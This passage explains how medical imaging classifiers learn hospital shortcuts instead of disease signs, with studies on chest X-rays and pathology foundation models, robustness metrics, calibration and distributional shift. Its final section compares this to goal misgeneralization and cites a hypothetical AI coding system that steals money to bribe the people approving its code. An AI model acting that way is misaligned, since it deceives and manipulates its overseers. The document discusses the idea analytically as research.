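A new classifier could identify the hospital with 98.9% accuracy from the ordinary features and 85.0% from the altered ones, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. On X-rays from a public challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.780 with the ordinary features and 0.724 with the altered ones. Results with the altered features also varied about five times as much over three training runs. On CheXpert, the altered features gave the higher AUC, 0.800 against 0.731, but only eight of those 202 images showed pneumonia.

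The study provides less evidence about new hospitals than it appears to. The RSNA challenge's organisers took its X-rays from the NIH's own collection and had radiologists relabel them, so that test changed the labels more than the hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba also trained the pneumonia layer at one hospital, so the model could not have learned a hospital shortcut that removing hospital information from the features would correct.

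*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, August 2026) extended the question to vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with text. It found that a classifier could still recover an image's source from the features. The method that removed the most source information also reduced the model's usefulness the most. The "source" was a folder name in the dataset, which may not correspond to a hospital. A similar trade-off for hospitals is still plausible, because if one hospital's patients are sicker, some of the features that identify the hospital also describe the disease, and removing them discards information about both.

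### Tissue slides

The most systematic measurements come from pathology, where laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. Researchers there increasingly use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images and reused for different tasks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models and could use them to identify the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. They also traced the errors of classifiers built on these models to images of other cancers from the same hospital, which is evidence that the hospital affected the diagnosis.

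In June 2026 Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published PathoROB, a larger test covering 20 models and 34 medical centres, in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

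PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, compares the two kinds of information. For each patch of tissue, it looks at the patches with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour:

index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number from the same tissue class but another hospital, and OS is the number from another class but the same hospital. If six neighbours share only the class and two share only the hospital, the index is 0.75. This comes closer to measuring use than a hospital classifier does, because a diagnostic tool that goes by similarity would be misled by exactly the neighbours counted in OS. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, as *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports from an earlier version of the work.

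*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) describes a method that trains a model to give matching features to the same tissue under different stains and scanners. It raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, from between 0.47 and 0.86 to between 0.84 and 0.91. Average accuracy in identifying the tissue class from similar patches changed by at most 0.005. The team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which favours the method on that index, but all seven models also improved on a separate set of cancer classification tasks. So removing traces of the hospital need not reduce accuracy much if one has images of the same tissue from several scanners. Such images are much harder to obtain for chest X-rays, because each one exposes the patient to more radiation.

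### Rankings, thresholds and heatmaps at new hospitals

In November 2026, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria reported the most detailed recent test on chest X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14. One had the same 121-layer design as CheXNet, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. They tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network.

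The networks still ranked patients well. For the CheXNet design, the average AUC on the eight findings labelled at both the NIH and Stanford fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The labels probably explain part of the rise, since five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label and software had produced the NIH's. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports larger AUC losses, of 0.2 to 0.3, for some models trained on CheXpert and tested on other public collections.

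Decision thresholds, the scores above which a network reports a disease, transferred badly between hospitals. With thresholds set on NIH images, the CheXNet design detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (one case in 121). Its AUC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if all the scores fall at a new hospital and almost every patient drops below the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before using a model.

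Few studies would detect a model's reliance on the hospital. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and could confirm that 173 included an independent external test. Only ten reported whether the model's probabilities were accurate or how uncertain its predictions were.

Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether a saliency map could warn a doctor that a particular prediction was wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a network relying on other areas is more likely to be wrong. At the NIH, this measure separated correct from incorrect positive predictions no better than chance for the CheXNet design (AUC 0.484). It did somewhat better in Hanoi (0.618). However, an error detector calibrated at the NIH to combine the measure with the network's confidence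 gave the measure the wrong sign in Hanoi, which made the detector worse there. Across both networks and all three sites, the results ruled out any improvement above 0.011 from adding the maps to such a detector.

The maps failed because they usually highlighted the chest even when the prediction was wrong. Highlighting the chest also could not rule out a hospital shortcut, because 64 pixels from the centre of an X-ray can be enough to identify where it came from. The network's confidence was a better but still modest guide to which predictions were wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the CheXNet design's positive predictions were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive predictions reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it to 50.3%.

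## The case as a parable of shortcut learning and distributional shift, 2020 to 2026

The 2018 study reached a wide audience outside medicine through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that many odd failures of neural networks share one cause: the networks learn rules that work on standard tests but fail elsewhere. The three main examples in its introduction are a network that recognised cows by the grass around them, a language model that seemed to reason but relied on superficial patterns, and the pneumonia network, which is introduced with the words "worse yet".

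### Four kinds of rule

Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcut learning with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the shapes changed places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training images equally well, so nothing in the data favoured the intended one.

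They then sort rules by the tests that each one passes. The last column here applies their scheme to chest X-rays.

| Kind of rule | Training images | Internal test | External test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Fails | Fails | Fails | Call every image with a white pixel pneumonia |
| Overfit | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise the label of each training image |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Rank images by hospital |
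| Intended | Works | Works | Works | Detect signs of pneumonia in the lungs |

Ranking images by hospital fits the third row if the internal test combines Mount Sinai and the NIH, where its AUC is 0.861. At Indiana it gives every image the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Its AUC is also 0.5 on Mount Sinai's test images alone, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the choice of internal test. A rule that detects chest drains poses the opposite difficulty, because it may also pass the external test.

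The pooled model doesn't belong in any single row, because it used both the hospital and real signs of disease. Zech's essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows a similar mixture in a heatmap for an enlarged heart, where the heart had high values but so did the laterality marker and the word "PORTABLE".

### How the story changed

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the pneumonia model had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token. It could combine the hospital system with its pneumonia prevalence to make reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

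That account describes two networks as if they were one. The near-perfect accuracy and the token heatmaps come from the separate hospital classifier. Within each hospital, the pooled pneumonia model ranked patients about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone, so it had apparently learned a similar amount about pneumonia. The quoted phrase is true of the ranking by hospital, which uses no images.

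Still, Geirhos and colleagues had good reason to choose the example. A ranking that ignored the images achieved most of the pooled model's score of 0.931, and that score did depend heavily on the hospital. The emphasis on tokens also had a basis in the original paper. In the caption to the token heatmaps, Zech and colleagues wrote that models can use such features "to indirectly predict disease" when the features correlate with prevalence.

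Later accounts of the case were less accurate. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay by three of the same authors, states that the classifier "only looked at token types". But Zech and colleagues had reported that their networks "did not require this indicator", because they could identify the hospital from most parts of the image. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) wrote that the system had learned to identify metal tokens, but they didn't mention that pneumonia prevalence differed between hospitals. Without that difference, the tokens would not have helped predict pneumonia.

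By 2022, the case was being retold with watermarks in place of the tokens. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) cited Geirhos and colleagues for a model that relied on watermarks "instead of lung pathophysiology". A watermark is added to a finished image, whereas the token was in the picture from the start. Both versions suggest a clue that one could simply cover up, which the original study's results contradict.

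Heavy reliance on a shortcut is poor evidence that a network has learned nothing else, as an experiment by Palepu and Beam shows. They stamped symbols for five chest findings on 90% of their training X-rays, and the symbols matched the labels nine times in ten. The resulting CNN had an average AUC of 1.000 on test images with the right symbols and 0.001 on images with the wrong ones. On X-rays with no symbols, it reached 0.872, compared with 0.866 for the same design trained without symbols. The network had learned to detect the diseases, but it relied on the symbols when they were present.

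Zech's 2018 essay was more careful than most retellings. It concluded that CNNs learn some features specific to a hospital and others that work elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also uses more careful wording, listing a chest X-ray's acquisition site and its laterality markings as separate shortcuts.

### Which distribution shifted

Writers also use the case to illustrate distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes five kinds, and at least four of them occur in the 2018 study:

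- **Prevalence shift:** the disease becomes more or less common. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and about 1% at the NIH and Indiana.
- **Annotation shift:** the standard for labelling changes. Mount Sinai's labels followed a looser standard than the others.
- **Acquisition shift:** scanners, settings or image processing change.
- **Population shift:** the patients differ. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai, 50 at Indiana and 47 at the NIH.
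- **Manifestation shift:** the disease itself looks different. This is plausible if bedridden patients have more advanced pneumonia, but Zech and colleagues did not measure it.

Different kinds of shift need different remedies. If only prevalence changes and the disease looks the same, one can correct the model's probabilities for the new prevalence, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains. A change in the labelling standard may require relabelling images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that some methods that work well against acquisition shift fail when prevalence has changed.

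The hospital shortcut involves both prevalence and acquisition, and Bayes' rule shows how they combine:

odds of pneumonia after seeing the lungs = likelihood ratio × odds before.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a given appearance of the lungs is in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Suppose a patch in the lung has a likelihood ratio of 2. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before seeing the patch are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52. Doubling them gives 1.04, or a probability of about 51%. At the NIH, the odds are 0.012/0.988 = 0.012, which double to give a probability of about 2.4%. With the same patch, a patient at Mount Sinai is therefore 21 times as likely as one at the NIH to have the label "pneumonia".

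Differences in how X-rays are taken reveal the hospital, so the network can learn to start from a pneumonia probability of 0.52 for one style of image and 0.012 for another. These starting probabilities are right only while pneumonia is as common in each style of image as it was in the training data.

### The calibration objection

One might object that a good model should do this. A network that ignored the hospital would start from the overall prevalence in the two collections, about 10%, and give both patients a probability of about 19%. That is far too low for the patient at Mount Sinai and far too high for the one at the NIH. Kina and Petersen argue more generally that ordinary training calibrates a model to the prevalence in each group it can distinguish. On this view, a shortcut is partly a consequence of making probabilities accurate.

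The objection is correct about probabilities in the training hospitals, but it is a poor defence of the pooled model's 0.931 for three reasons.

First, the association can change. If Mount Sinai opened an outpatient clinic with the same scanners and tokens but a prevalence of 1%, the patient in the example would have a 2% chance of pneumonia, and the network would still give 51%. The 2018 study contains evidence of this kind of error. When Zech and colleagues plotted the Mount Sinai model's predictions for NIH images against the actual results, the slope was 0.047, where 1 would be ideal. The difference in prevalence alone could produce a similar slope. As the likelihood ratio rises from one half to 2, the probability rises by 30 percentage points at Mount Sinai's prevalence and by 1.8 points at the NIH's, which gives a slope of about 0.06.

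Second, knowing the hospital does not help rank patients within it. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which patients there have pneumonia, and the hospital's base rate gives all of them the same starting probability. The relevant AUC is therefore 0.805, which the pooled model reached within Mount Sinai.

Third, the network learns how often X-rays are labelled as pneumonia, which is not quite how often patients have it. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% comes from Mount Sinai's looser labelling, and a model calibrated to that difference reproduces it.

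A network also doesn't need to infer the hospital from the image, because staff already know which hospital they are in. Kina and Petersen's method for chest drains removes each group's prevalence from the prediction and substitutes a common one. With a common prevalence of 10%, the predictions of 51% and 2.4% both become 18%. Staff could then enter the local prevalence themselves and update it when it changes. This would make the assumed prevalence visible, but it would not stop a doctor from counting the same evidence twice.

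### Why a lower AUC needs another cause

The usual explanation of the shortcut is that the network learned the wrong starting odds for a new hospital. That can make its probabilities badly wrong, and a threshold set elsewhere can then miss almost every case, but it can't lower the AUC there. On the scale of log odds, the prediction is

score = log(likelihood ratio from the lungs) + c,

where c is the offset for the hospital. If c is the same for every image at the new hospital, adding it leaves their order unchanged, and AUC depends only on order. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) shows the same effect in models that predict antibiotic resistance. Adjusting the predictions to the prevalence at a new site made the probabilities more accurate and left the AUC exactly as it was.

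If the AUC at Indiana really fell from 0.732 for the balanced cohort to 0.641 for the most unbalanced one, something other than a constant offset must have caused the drop.

One possible explanation is an offset in the network's scores that varies from image to image. Indiana's X-rays come from neither training hospital, and some may look more like Mount Sinai's and others more like the NIH's. Suppose a network orders 80% of pairs correctly from the lungs, but half of the new hospital's images, chosen at random, get a large offset. In half of all pairs, both images have the same offset, and the network still orders 80% of these correctly. In the other half, the offset decides the order, which is then right half the time. The AUC falls to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65.

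The other possible cause is that the network learned less about the lungs in the first place. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common training objective encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. The two causes would need different repairs, because adjusting the scores can't make up for what the network never learned. AUCs within each training hospital would help distinguish the two causes, but for these cohorts Zech and colleagues compared only the combined AUC with the AUC at Indiana.

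### Comparison with goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers study a related failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal even though the feedback in training was correct. The standard example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the far right, usually ignoring the coin.

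*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists the pneumonia study as another example, though only as a possible interpretation, with "detect pneumonia" as the intended goal and "detect hospital" as the misgeneralized one. The paper's definition requires only that a system's behaviour in the new setting amount to doing some other task well. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

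In both cases, the training feedback favoured correct answers, but an unintended clue was correlated with the target. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong. The X-ray case fits this distinction a little less neatly because the two hospitals' labels followed different standards.

The hospital was also a much weaker clue than direction was in CoinRun, where an agent that always ran to the right lost nothing in training because the coin was always there. But two-thirds of Mount Sinai's X-rays were negative for pneumonia, so a network that detected only the hospital would have done worse in training than one that also used the lungs.

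By Shah and colleagues' definition, the case is a rather weak example. A pure hospital detector would do no better than chance at Indiana, but the pooled model had an AUC of 0.815 there, so "detect hospital" poorly describes what it did. The case fits better in the wider category of spurious correlations.

The remedy for CoinRun, more varied training data, does not carry over neatly to the X-ray models either. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent find coins anywhere, because it removed the misleading association. In the X-ray study, the misleading association arose when a second hospital's data was added.

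The largest difference is that a classifier takes no actions. It converts an image into a number, and the number has no effect on the next image. According to CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that pursues approval of its code and eventually steals money to bribe the people who approve it. The pneumonia study is evidence that training can reward an unintended rule without anyone noticing, but it is not evidence about whether a system would plan or deceive to follow one.

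Several recent texts on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, illustrate the same lesson with other examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use a cow detector that fails when the cow is on sand. They propose replacing a single training objective with many separate requirements, each with its own data and pass mark, and holding some back for testing. If each hospital were a separate requirement, a high score on the combined images could not make up for a failure at one of them.

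*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the chest drain as an example of a shortcut. In its method, a language model judges which of an X-ray network's internal features are not evidence of a collapsed lung, without any labels for drains. This addresses a weakness of most remedies, which require someone to know the shortcut in advance.

*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent parallel to the hospital case, and it opens with disease models that rely on the hospital or the equipment. The researchers selected X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart was X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. A network trained on these images was 97.9% accurate while the pattern held and about 40% accurate when the researchers reversed it. They suggest that the network may have relied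 primarily on how the X-ray was taken. It probably did not rely on that alone, because a network that detected only the direction would have been wrong about nearly every image in the reversed test.
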